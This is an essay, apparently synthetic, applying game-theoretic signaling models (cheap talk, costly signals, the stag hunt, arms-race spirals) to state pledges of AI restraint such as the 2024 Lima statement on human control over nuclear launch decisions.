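# When costless state pledges carry information: cheap talk, audience costs and tying hands, applied to AI restraint

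## What a pledge of restraint must do to be believed

A restraint pledge is a government's declaration, without a treaty behind it, that it will not do something it is able to do, such as using nuclear weapons first. Such a pledge takes almost nothing to make, and a government with bad intentions can make it as easily as one with good intentions. Since about 1960, economists and political scientists have studied when one party has reason to believe what another says about its intentions, though mostly with threats of war in mind. Governments have begun to make restraint pledges about artificial intelligence, and it is far from obvious that the theory of threats applies to these pledges.

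### The Lima statement

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, and each government published its own account. The paragraph on AI in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that the leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses almost the same words, but with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". The American account also has a sentence about developing military AI prudently, which the Chinese account lacks.

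The statement had no legal force, and neither government mentioned inspections, penalties or any way to complain about a breach. Affirming a need is weaker than making a promise, and the sentence covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the software that might interpret radar data or recommend a response to the person deciding. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that neither side made its restraint depend on the other's. On their reading, the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and each already favored the policy for its own reasons.

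Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). But he also said the agreement did not arise from any concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, The Edge Singapore reported. A sceptic could argue that if neither side suspected the other, neither learned much from the pledge, and that a country planning to automate its launch decisions would have had little reason to refuse to sign.

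*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), written by an analyst for the British think tank Chatham House, takes a more favourable view. It credits the statement with reducing concern that major powers might consider automating these decisions, and with showing that they could agree on the subject at all. The first claim need not contradict Sullivan, who spoke only of what was imminent, because a government may be sure of its rival's plans for next year but unsure of its plans for the next decade. The second claim holds even if the sceptic is right about everything else, since two governments that can agree on one sentence may be able to agree on more.

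The two governments published matching sentences in Lima, but two years later they had built little on them. After Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged that AI remain under human control, but it records no agreement on military decisions. The two leaders also issued a declaration that day with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, on nuclear risk and other matters. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text, which does not mention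 AI.

### What a rival learns from a pledge

Signaling theory, the part of game theory that deals with such cases, starts from the rival's uncertainty about a state's *type*, meaning what the state privately is or wants. Suppose there are only two types: restrained states, which mean to hold back, and aggressive states, which would break their word if they gained by it. A *signal* is any statement or action that might affect the rival's estimate of the type. The rival's estimate before the signal is its *prior*, which it updates using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

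If a rival initially thinks a state is 50% likely to be restrained, and restrained states always pledge, then how much a pledge should change that estimate depends on how often aggressive states also pledge. Suppose there are 100 states, 50 of each type, and aggressive states pledge half the time. Then 75 states pledge, of which 50 are restrained, so the rival should think a state that pledges is 67% likely to be restrained.

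| How often aggressive states pledge | States pledging, out of 100 | Belief in restraint after a pledge | Belief in restraint after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100 | 50% | No state stays silent |
| Half the time | 75 | 67% | 0% |
| Never | 50 | 100% | 0% |

A message is *informative* if it should change the rival's estimate of the government's type. The pledge in the top row is sincere in half the cases but uninformative, because every government makes it. A restrained government's pledge can be informative only if aggressive governments sometimes don't make it.

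The effect of a pledge also depends on how likely the rival already thinks it is that the state is restrained. If the rival starts at 10%, a pledge that aggressive states make half the time raises its belief only to 18%. If it starts at 95%, which may be closer to the mood in Lima, the same pledge raises it to a little over 97%. The sceptic's two questions about Lima point to separate weaknesses. A pledge can fail to inform because every type of state would make it, or because the rival was already nearly certain.

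Small changes in belief can decide what a rival does. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a country that fears a competitor will use advanced AI to gain overwhelming power, and that must choose between attacking early and waiting. Suppose the country loses 4 if it attacks. If it waits, it loses 10 if the competitor turns out to be aggressive, and nothing otherwise. When it believes there is a 50% chance that the competitor will show restraint, its expected loss from waiting is 5, so it attacks. At 67%, the expected loss from waiting is about 3.3, so it waits. The tipping point is 60%. Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance may therefore be enough to keep a worried rival from attacking.

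So far the example has assumed how often aggressive states pledge, but they choose whether to pledge, and that choice undermines a costless pledge. Suppose the rival reads pledges as in the middle row, and so waits whenever it hears one. Every aggressive state now does better by pledging, since the pledge is costless and the state benefits when the rival waits. All of them pledge, the rival's belief falls back to 50%, and the rival attacks after all. The bottom row fails in the same way, only faster, because there the rival trusts the pledge completely.

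An *equilibrium* is a pattern of play in which no party would gain by changing its own conduct and everyone's beliefs fit that conduct. In a *separating equilibrium*, as in the bottom row, the types send different messages, so the message reveals the type. In a *pooling equilibrium*, as in the top row, they send the same message, and the rival keeps its prior belief. With these payoffs and a free pledge, only pooling is stable. *Cheap talk* is communication that costs nothing, cannot be checked and does not change anyone's payoffs. It can still inform when the two types want different reactions from the rival, which is directly relevant to Lima.

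Otherwise something must make the pledge less attractive to the aggressive type, and a statement or action with that property is a *costly signal*. Michael Spence's "Job Market Signaling" (1973) gave the classic treatment, in which employers cannot observe how productive an applicant is but can see a diploma. The diploma can be informative even if schooling teaches nothing. Suppose less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers 2, and a year of study costs the first group 1 and the second 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else, the more productive workers study (2 minus 0.75 is more than 1) and the less productive do not (2 minus 1.5 is less than 1). The diploma distinguishes the two groups only because study costs them different amounts.

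Robert Jervis had made a related point about states in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He distinguished signals, whose meaning rests on convention and which a liar can send as easily as anyone, from indices, which are conduct that observers take as evidence because they think it is hard to fake. An ambassador's assurance is a signal in this sense, while dismantling a missile is closer to an index. Later writers, and the chapters that follow, use "signal" for both.

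Public declarations can be hard to classify as cheap talk or costly signals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts a government's public statements of AI policy among the costly signals, reasoning that a government suffers political or reputational damage if it goes back on them. Patell and Guest treat private diplomatic assurances as a textbook case of cheap talk. Both can be right, because the same sentence can be either, depending on whether anyone would punish the speaker for breaking it. That can't be determined from the text of a pledge alone.

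### Informative and binding pledges

A rival wants to know what the other state is like (its type) only to predict what that state will do, and it can sometimes predict this without knowing the type. A pledge is *binding* if it changes what the sender will later want to do, whatever the sender's type. Thomas Schelling made this idea central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), arguing that a party to a conflict can gain by visibly giving up some of its freedom to act.

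Patell and Guest's model shows that a pledge can bind a state without revealing its type. An aggressive state would gain, say, 5 from exploiting its rival but lose 6 as a penalty for breaking its pledge. It would be worse off by 1 if it broke the pledge, so it keeps it. A restrained state would gain nothing from exploitation. Both types pledge, so the rival still puts the chance that it faces an aggressive state at 50%, but it can now count on restraint from either type. This outcome is possible in the model whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain. If the penalty were only 4, an aggressive state could gain by pledging and then cheating.

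The reverse case is a pledge that informs without binding. Suppose that only governments already convinced that a machine should never launch a nuclear weapon would affirm this at a summit. The Lima sentence would then reveal a good deal about Biden's and Xi's views in November 2024. It would not stop a successor with other views from changing course without penalty, and Biden left office two months later. Information about a government's type loses value as that type changes, which in a democracy can happen at the next election. A binding pledge can still constrain later leaders if the penalty for breaking it remains in place.

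Whether a restrained government needs to inform its rival or bind itself depends on why the rival is afraid. If the rival mistakes a peaceful state for a dangerous one, information is enough. If the state would be tempted to break its word later, being truthful about its present wishes won't help, and it needs to change its incentives. In practice a pledge often does both, as Patell and Guest note, because one that the rival believes also puts the speaker's reputation at stake. The two standard ways to make a pledge costly are a penalty that applies only if the state breaks it ("tying hands") and a cost incurred in advance ("sinking costs"). They differ in whether they can bind the state.

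### Threats and assurances

A threat is meant to convince a rival that it will suffer if it acts in a certain way, and an assurance is meant to convince it that it will not be harmed or exploited. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling observed that each depends on the other. When a gunman orders a stranger to halt, the stranger has no reason to obey unless he also believes the implied promise that he will not be shot if he does.

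However, a rival doubts threats and assurances for different reasons. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the sender, so the rival doubts that the sender will act, whereas keeping an assurance means passing up a gain, so the rival doubts that the sender will go on refraining. Patell and Guest therefore had to reverse the penalty when they adapted the political scientist James Fearon's model of threats. In Fearon's model the penalty falls on a leader who backs down from a fight, and in theirs it falls on a state that attacks the rival it promised to leave alone.

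The incentive to bluff also differs between threats and assurances, which is the more serious difficulty. A state that cares more about a disputed territory will generally give up more to have its threat believed, so a signal that requires a large enough sacrifice can deter bluffers. With assurances, the bluffer may be willing to sacrifice more than the sincere state, because an aggressive state gains everything a restrained one does from a calm rival and can also exploit that rival. A threat is also tested publicly whenever someone defies it, whereas a state can quietly break a promise of restraint whenever it chooses. These problems don't make assurances hopeless, but findings about threats need further argument before anyone applies them to promises.

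### Two pledges about frontier AI

The Lima statement is an undemanding test case, because few governments want a machine to start a nuclear war. Two hypothetical pledges would require more of a state. In the *training pledge*, a state declares that for a stated period no one under its jurisdiction will train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of the day) with more than a set amount of computing power. In the *non-subjugation pledge*, it declares that it will never use powerful AI to subjugate its rivals, even if it acquires systems that would let it do so. Patell and Guest study the non-subjugation pledge in detail for the United States. They accept that such a decisive advantage might prove technically impossible, and that rivals might go to war for fear of it.

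A training limit and the non-subjugation pledge address different worries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of controls built into AI chips, divides the assurances that states would want from one another into those about the balance of power and those about sovereignty. A training limit mainly concerns the balance of power, because it is meant to keep any one state from pulling far ahead. The non-subjugation pledge concerns sovereignty, and a state that makes it concedes that the balance may shift.

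The two pledges are also tested at different times. A state that breaks the training pledge must do so while its rivals are still strong enough to respond if they find out. The non-subjugation pledge is seriously tested only once the state is powerful enough to ignore its rivals.

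## Shared interests: when costless words can inform

In the last chapter's example, a costless pledge failed because aggressive and restrained states wanted the same reaction from the rival. Costless words can inform when the sender wants the listener to know the truth, or something close to it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how closely the two sides' preferences must align for this to happen. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver chooses an action that affects how well both of them do.

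Suppose a nuclear power finds a flaw in software that both it and its rival use to interpret radar data. It knows how serious the flaw is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can tell the rival, which then decides how much of its own system to take out of service. The rival wants its response to match the seriousness of the flaw. The discoverer wants the rival to go a little further, because a false alarm on the rival's side could kill the discoverer's citizens, but not much further, because losing its radar would frighten the rival. The *bias*, b, is the gap between the response the sender (here, the discoverer) wants and the one the receiver (the rival) would choose if it knew the truth. Let b be 1/20. For a flaw of 0.40, the rival would choose 0.40 and the discoverer would want 0.45.

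### Why exact honesty unravels

If the rival believed exact reports, the discoverer would report 0.45 when the truth was 0.40. The rival would learn to subtract 0.05, the discoverer would then add 0.10, and this would never settle. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that this argument assumes words must have a precise meaning. If the rival draws only one of a few conclusions, claiming the next one up may exaggerate too much to tempt the discoverer.

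The uniform case, in which every degree of seriousness is equally likely, shows how this works. Let each side's loss grow with the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted. The discoverer says only which of several ranges the flaw falls in, and the rival's best response is the midpoint of that range. For the pattern to be stable, a discoverer whose flaw lies exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two messages. If the lower range has width w and the upper one width v, the lower response is w/2 below the border and the upper one v/2 above it, while the response the discoverer wants is b above it. The two messages are equally good when w/2 + b = v/2 − b, which means that v = w + 4b. Each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 in this example. Three ranges fit:

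| Message | True seriousness of the flaw | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 2/15 (about 0.13) | 0.07 |
| "Moderate" | 2/15 to 7/15 (about 0.47) | 0.30 |
| "Serious" | 7/15 to 1 | 0.73 |

A fourth range would not fit, because the four widths would add up to 1.2 even if the lowest range had almost no width. With a flaw of 0.40, the discoverer wants a response of 0.45. The response to "moderate" is 0.15 too low and the response to "serious" is 0.28 too high, so the discoverer truthfully reports "moderate".

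These vague messages cut the rival's average squared error by about four fifths compared with hearing nothing. They are vaguest at the top of the scale, the direction in which the discoverer is tempted to exaggerate. As the bias b grows, the discoverer can credibly distinguish fewer ranges. Once b reaches 1/4, it cannot distinguish even two, so its message conveys nothing, although both sides still agree that a worse flaw deserves a stronger response. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such patterns exist in general and supplied a correct one, so the result stands.

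However small the bias, the two sides may not settle on an informative pattern. If the rival ignores what the discoverer says, the discoverer has no reason to choose its words with care, and if the words bear no relation to the truth, the rival is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every game of costless talk has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie, since a listener normally starts from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then asks why the speaker would want it believed. It is more plausible between governments that have spent decades dismissing each other's statements as propaganda, and neither could escape it by becoming more truthful on its own.

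### Two tests for a message

Farrell and Rabin's simplest example is a job interview. A firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and does not know whether the applicant, Sally, is able. An able Sally would enjoy the demanding job and be bored in the other, while a less able Sally would be miserable in the demanding one. She therefore tells the truth, and the firm believes her. Now suppose the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability. Her claim to be able then carries no information, because she would make it either way. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. Sally's claim is self-signaling in the first case but not in the second. The costless pledge in the last chapter was not self-signaling either.

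A statement about the speaker's own plans faces another test, because the speaker can still change those plans. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to carry out the plan. If Susan and Roberto want to eat together and she tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests, because she would not want him to believe it if she were going elsewhere, and once he believes it she wants to go there.

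Suppose instead that Susan and Roberto are business partners, and each chooses whether to work hard. If both work hard they get 7 each, and if neither does they get 6 each. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan's promise to work hard fails both tests: she wants Roberto to believe it whatever she intends, and if he does she gains by slacking. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, and talk alone can't get players who care only about these payoffs to cooperate. A promise can also be self-committing without being self-signaling. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection to relying on talk in the stag hunt, which the next chapter covers.

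### Why rivals mislead each other

Hostile governments usually share fewer interests than two people choosing a restaurant together. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should usually leave both better off than fighting, and honest answers would help them find it. But a state that wants to avoid war also wants a good settlement, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

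Suppose that states A and B dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. A takes as much as it likes, and B then accepts or fights. War would cost A 10. It would cost B 10 if B is resolute and 40 if B is reluctant, and only B knows which it is. A resolute B expects 40 from a war (50 minus 10), so it will accept any division that leaves it at least 40, whereas a reluctant B will settle for 10. If A took less from any state that announced it was resolute, a reluctant B would announce it too, so A ignores the announcement. If A thinks the two types equally likely, it does best to take 90. A reluctant B accepts this, while a resolute B fights and leaves A with an expected 40, so A averages 65. Taking 60 would avoid war but bring in only 60. War therefore breaks out whenever B is resolute. Both sides would then prefer a division of 55 for A and 45 for B to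 fighting, but A has no reason to believe B when it says it is resolute.

Fearon proved that in a model of this kind costless announcements leave the risk of war unchanged, and noted that they can matter in other bargaining settings. States may also have reason to hide their strength or their hostility. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, cites the French diplomat François de Callières, who advised in 1716 that a prince should threaten an enemy only just before striking, so that it has no time to find allies. A government that followed this advice would have good reason to sound peaceful until it was ready to strike, so Fearon's argument weakens assurances at least as much as threats.

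### How private diplomacy still informs

The political scientist Robert Trager has done much to explain why diplomats nevertheless listen to each other. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied, privately and delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The reply was costless and no domestic audience heard it, but from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

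Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that the reply was believable because it was risky for Germany. Russia might have responded by allying with France, Germany's enemy since their war six years earlier, and Germany would not have taken that risk if it had cared little about Austria. Game theorists still call such a signal costless, because any harm comes only from the listener's reaction.

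Some invented figures show when this works. Suppose that a successful threat is worth 20 to a state that cares deeply about the issue and 10 to one that cares less. If the target refuses, it also arms or finds new allies, which leaves either state worse off by 20. When the target gives way 60% of the time, threatening is worth 4 on average to the state that cares deeply (12 minus 8) and minus 2 to the one that cares less (6 minus 8). Only the determined state threatens, so the target learns which kind of state it faces. If the target gave way 80% of the time, both would threaten and it would learn nothing. At 30% neither would, and a determined state might prefer to conceal its hostility and attack without warning. This example assumes the target's behaviour, which Trager's model derives, but in that model too, talk informs only while the temptations to overstate and to understate one's resolve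 are roughly in balance. A threat that is believed can provoke the target. When the United States demanded in November 1941 that Japan leave China, Japan took the threat seriously and attacked the American fleet.

How much a state demands can also reveal how determined it is. Trager showed in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) that a state demanding everything reduces its chance of a compromise, which a less determined state would be unwilling to do. In 1859 Austria rejected a proposal that it and Piedmont-Sardinia both pull back their forces, and insisted that Piedmont move first. The British ambassador concluded that there was no hope of a compromise, and Austria went to war that spring.

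In Kristopher Ramsay's model, states can also choose between fighting at once and trying to negotiate. A hard line may win better terms, but it may also persuade the other side that negotiating is pointless. Some states therefore speak softly and accept weaker terms. *Cheap talk diplomacy, voluntary negotiations, and variable bargaining power* (Ramsay 2011) shows that talk can then reveal information, coordinate the two sides' actions and change the probability of war, even in a single crisis with no reputations at stake.

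The historical evidence comes mainly from the British Foreign Office. In *Diplomacy* (2017), Trager used its confidential papers and found that about half of the conclusions officials drew about other powers between the Crimean War and the First World War came from diplomatic encounters. This shows that experienced officials took words seriously, though not that they were right to. In *Roundtable XI-16* (2020), by Maddux, Hall and colleagues, Anne Sartori adds that diplomats may report what they hear through diplomatic channels because that is their job, and may slant it to win an argument at home. Todd Hall doubts that the findings apply far beyond a small group of European powers that understood diplomacy in the same way. Trager replied that the models do depend on shared expectations, and that scholars may have to look beyond rational choice to learn where those come from. The need for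 shared expectations is awkward for Washington and Beijing, which have had little practice in talking to each other about AI.

These mechanisms explain threats, but most do not apply to promises of restraint. A threat is believable because it may lead the target to arm. An assurance makes the target relax, which is what an aggressive state wants, so the logic of 1876 gives no reason to believe an assurance.

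Trager also found that diplomats can convince each other of their resolve on one issue by admitting that they lack it on another. Refusing one limit on AI would not similarly show that a government is sincere about accepting another. If a government promised to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions but openly refused to limit AI in battlefield targeting, its refusal would show only that it cares more about being believed on nuclear weapons, and a government planning to cheat on nuclear weapons would care most about being believed there.

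Ramsay's mechanism holds up best, because a conciliatory statement can weaken a state's bargaining position in later talks. But the statement shows only that the state wants to negotiate, and a state can sincerely want talks without intending to keep every promise it makes before they begin.

### The Lima statement

On MacCarthy and Schonander's reading, each government at Lima announced a policy it already favored for its own reasons, which is a good argument that both will keep to it. Neither gains by letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so neither is tempted to cheat, and in this sense the pledge is credible. But a credible pledge can still be uninformative if other states already knew that the government making it had no reason to break it.

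The sceptic in the last chapter doubted that a government planning to automate its launch decisions would refuse to sign. That doubt remains even though both sides dread an accidental war. A government that had secretly automated its launches would still want its rival to believe otherwise, because a reassured rival is less likely to automate its own. The pledge therefore seems to fail the self-signaling test, even though the two sides' interests overlap more here than almost anywhere else.

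A costless pledge to keep humans in control does inform if some states would automate retaliation to deter an attack. Such a state would want its rival to know that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation, so promising human control would defeat the purpose. Suppose a rival is 90% sure that a state will keep humans in control, and that half of the states that would automate would do so for this reason and refuse to sign. Of every 100 states in this position, 95 would sign and 90 of those would keep humans in control, so a signature would lower the rival's doubt from 10% to just over 5%. History gives only weak support for the assumption that such states want their rivals to know. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were dead, and kept it secret from the Americans it might have deterred.

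The Lima statement may have told each side something about the other's preferences. Most models of crisis bargaining, including Fearon's, assume that states know what their rivals want but not how hard they will fight for it. Peter Bils and William Spaniel, in *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (2017), assume instead that a state is unsure which policy its rival prefers, and find that cheap talk can then bring about peace. A state that misleads its rival about which policy it prefers may only get an offer it likes less. If either government was unsure whether the other saw human control as a worthwhile goal or as a Western or Chinese talking point, the joint sentence would have helped to resolve that doubt, but it would not have shown what either side was doing in secret.

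So the pledge is credible and, at most, mildly informative. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest it might be a model for later understandings between the two countries. They propose that the countries exchange methods for testing AI models and for reducing a short list of technical risks, with neither side making its conduct depend on the other's. This resembles the case of the faulty radar software. Each government wants the other to avoid a catastrophic accident, so a report from one can be useful to the other even if the recipient suspects some exaggeration.

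### A pledge to limit training

Interests diverge more over the training pledge, a state's promise to cap the computing power used to train AI models. How much more depends on what governments think they would gain by breaking it. Suppose two AI powers face the payoffs of Susan and Roberto's business: 7 each if both respect the limit, 6 each if neither does, and 8 for a state that exceeds it alone, which leaves the other with 5. A costless pledge then carries no information, because each state wants its pledge to be believed whether or not it is true, and if its rival does believe the pledge, the state gains by secretly breaking it.

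Now suppose training alone is worth only 6.5, perhaps because a government fears it could lose control of the resulting model. A state that expects its rival to respect the limit now prefers to respect it too (7 against 6.5), so the pledge is self-committing. It is still not self-signaling, because a state that meant to train anyway would also want its rival to hold back.

If the danger were greater still, so that a state's payoff was 4 from training alone and 3 from training alongside its rival, the state would do best to respect the limit whatever its rival did. The training pledge would then be as credible as the Lima statement, for the same reason.

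| What a state gets if it trains | Rival respects the limit | Rival trains too | Costless pledge to respect the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead is valuable | 8 | 6 | Fails both tests |
| A lead is risky | 6.5 | 6 | Self-committing only |
| Training is dangerous to whoever does it | 4 | 3 | Kept for the state's own sake |

(A state that respects the limit gets 7 if its rival does the same and 5 if it does not.)

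The credibility of the pledge therefore depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks training is to itself, and on whether its rival knows this. A government cannot easily convince its rival by talking about the danger, because one that was racing ahead would also want its rival to believe that large training runs were too dangerous to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander expect a similar suspicion over open models, which anyone can download and modify. They argue that if Washington used the talks to press China to restrict these models, Beijing would see an attempt to hold back its AI industry. The American case would be even harder to believe because Washington's own policy is to encourage open models. Test results that Chinese engineers could reproduce would raise less suspicion, but a claim that the listener can check is no longer cheap talk.

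## Costless promises in arms races: the stag hunt and Aumann's objection

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though any of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will cooperate does better to chase a hare. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), Robert Jervis used this *stag hunt* to explain how states that don't want an arms race can end up in one. Both sides do best if neither arms, but each prefers to arm if it expects the other to. The theory in the last chapter mostly concerned threats, but here the important message is a promise to hold back.

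The payoffs below come from the game theorist Robert Aumann's "Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing" (1990), with the choices relabeled. The state's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| State arms | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Let p be the probability the state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back then gives the state 9p on average, and arming gives it 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p. Holding back is better only if p is greater than 7/8, or 87.5%. A state that is 80% sure its rival will hold back should therefore arm, even though both would be better off if neither did. The threshold is high because a state that holds back alone gets 0. If it got 6.9 instead, the threshold would fall to 1/11.

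### Aumann's objection

A pledge to hold back is self-committing in this game, because a state that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same. Aumann argued that the pledge is still uninformative, because every state wants its rival to hold back, whatever it plans to do itself. If the rival holds back, a state that also holds back gets 9 instead of 0, and a state that arms gets 8 instead of 7. A pledge presumably makes the rival more likely to hold back, if it has any effect, so a state that plans to arm also has a reason to pledge. The rival therefore can't tell from a pledge which kind of state it faces, and it should do whatever it would have done without one. An agreement is just two such pledges, so it too "conveys no information about what the players will do", as Aumann put it in a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000).

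Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. One reason, which Farrell had suggested in 1988, is that it may matter whether the speaker chooses a plan before or after speaking. A state that has already decided to arm gains by lying. But the only good reason to arm in this game is fear that the rival will, and a state that hasn't yet decided, and expects its rival to believe its pledge, no longer has that fear. It gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. Aumann's conclusion and Farrell's are each self-consistent, because states that expect their rivals to believe their pledges have reason to keep them, while states that expect disbelief have reason to arm.

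Another reply is that lying may carry a small penalty. A state that plans to arm gains only 1 if its rival believes its pledge, while a sincere state gains 9, so a small penalty would be enough to deter a false pledge. Charness points out that in a model by Sjaak Hurkens, even slight discomfort about lying leads both players to the better outcome. But a pledge that carries such a penalty is no longer cheap talk.

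### Promises in the laboratory

Charness tested the argument on 252 people in Barcelona, who played for money over ten rounds with changing partners. One partner wrote down an intended choice, the other read the note, and then both chose. With Aumann's payoffs (multiplied by ten), both partners cooperated in 86% of pairings, compared with only 17% when there were no notes. Across three versions of the game, which differed in how badly a lone cooperator fared, 95% of the notes promised cooperation, and the writers kept 94% of those promises.

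The results were much closer to Aumann's prediction when the writers had to choose before they wrote, and their partners knew this. About 82% of writers still promised to cooperate, but only 57% of those promises were true. Of the six groups of players, two cooperated almost all the time, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two stayed mixed. Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma, in which breaking a promise to cooperate always earned the writer more than keeping it. In that game, 79% of the notes promised cooperation, and the writers kept about a tenth of those promises.

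Talk was far less effective in the Manchester experiments reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997). Players announced their intentions simultaneously by computer and met a new opponent in every round. In a game with the same structure and 7/8 threshold as Aumann's, both players promised to cooperate in 130 pairings, but both kept the promise in only 32 of them. In a second game, a player who didn't cooperate earned the same whatever the opponent did, and so had nothing to gain by misleading anyone. Both players promised to cooperate in 148 pairings of that game, and both kept the promise in 137. People promised to cooperate about equally often in the two games, so the difference was in whether they meant it or trusted each other.

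The Manchester results also suggest that weak promises can do harm. In the game like Aumann's, announcements raised the share of pairings in which both players cooperated from 5.5% to 18.5%, but they also raised the share in which only one did from 27% to 47%. Given how others behaved, the most profitable strategy was to promise to cooperate and then not do so.

When Charness reran the Manchester game in Barcelona with one-way notes, both players cooperated in 84% of pairings, so the payoffs can't explain the gap between the two cities. Charness did not settle what does. Handwritten notes may be more convincing than typed ones, two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, or the students may have expected different things of each other. Governments probably resemble the less encouraging cases. They tend to issue joint statements, as in Lima, and by the time a leader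 speaks, an arms program may have been under way for years.

### How a few aggressive states can start an arms race

The players in these experiments knew one another's payoffs, but a government can't be sure that its rival is playing a stag hunt, since the rival might arm no matter what others do. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, asked how much damage this doubt can do.

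In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm, and each gets 0 if neither does. Arming has a cost, c, that only the state itself knows. It includes money and whatever else the leaders give up by arming. A state that holds back while its rival arms loses d, and a state that arms alone gains a small amount, μ. A state whose cost is below μ arms whatever its rival does. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 10, μ is 0.08, and c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 8. Then 1 state in 100 always arms.

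If a state thinks its rival will arm with probability q, it does better to arm when its cost of arming, c, is less than 0.08(1 − q) + 10q. If states expect only the 1% that always arm to do so, those with a cost below about 0.18 will arm, which is 2.2% of states. But their rivals can work this out too, and once states expect 2.2% to arm, all those with a cost below 0.30 will arm, which is 3.8% of states. By the fifteenth step of this reasoning, every state arms. Yet in 98% of pairings neither state is one that always arms, and both would have been better off if neither had armed.

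Baliga and Sjöström proved that a spiral of this kind makes the arms race certain if, for every c, the share of states with costs below c is at least c/d. This holds however rare the states that always arm are. When states with low costs are rarer than the condition requires, the spiral can stop partway. The spiral also depends on each state being unsure of the other's cost. If everyone knew one state's cost, and it was not very low, both states could hold back.

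### Which states say what

Now let each state announce "dove" or "hawk" before it decides. The obvious arrangement, in which aggressive states say "hawk" and peaceful ones "dove", fails for Aumann's reason. Saying "hawk" would lead the rival to arm, so an aggressive state would say "dove" instead. Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious arrangement that works, with three groups of states. In the numerical example they come out as follows:

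- Very tough states, with costs below 1.12 (14% of states), say "dove" and arm anyway.
- Fairly tough states, with costs between 1.12 and 1.58 (6%), say "hawk".
- Normal states, with costs above 1.58 (80%), say "dove" and mean it.

If both say "hawk", neither arms, because each then knows that the other is not a state that always arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", normal states do not arm and very tough ones do. The table gives the average payoff of each strategy for one state from each group when all other states follow this pattern.

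| State | Says "dove", then arms | Says "dove", holds back if the rival says "dove" | Says "hawk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough (cost 0.5) | **−0.44** | −1.42 | −0.47 |
| Fairly tough (cost 1.3) | −1.24 | −1.47 | **−1.23** |
| Normal (cost 5) | −4.94 | **−1.68** | −4.71 |

None of the three types gains by switching its message. A very tough state arms whatever happens and only wants its rival not to. Saying "dove" is the best way to achieve that, since most rivals are normal states that will believe it. A normal state would have to arm far more often if it said "hawk", and arming is expensive for it. The fairly tough state cares most about matching its rival. It doesn't want to trust a "dove" who may be lying, but it doesn't much want to arm against a peaceful state either. It does slightly better by saying "hawk", because that guarantees the two will do the same thing.

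After both states say "dove", each thinks it 85% likely that the other is normal, up from 80%. This small change matters because the states that say "hawk" are the ones that would have driven the spiral. With a 15% chance that the rival is lying, arming is worthwhile only for a state whose cost of arming is below about 1.55, and no normal state's cost is that low. Both sides hold back in 65% of pairings, compared with none when they can't talk. If only 1 state in 1,000 always armed, the figure would be 86%, and it approaches 100% as such states become rarer.

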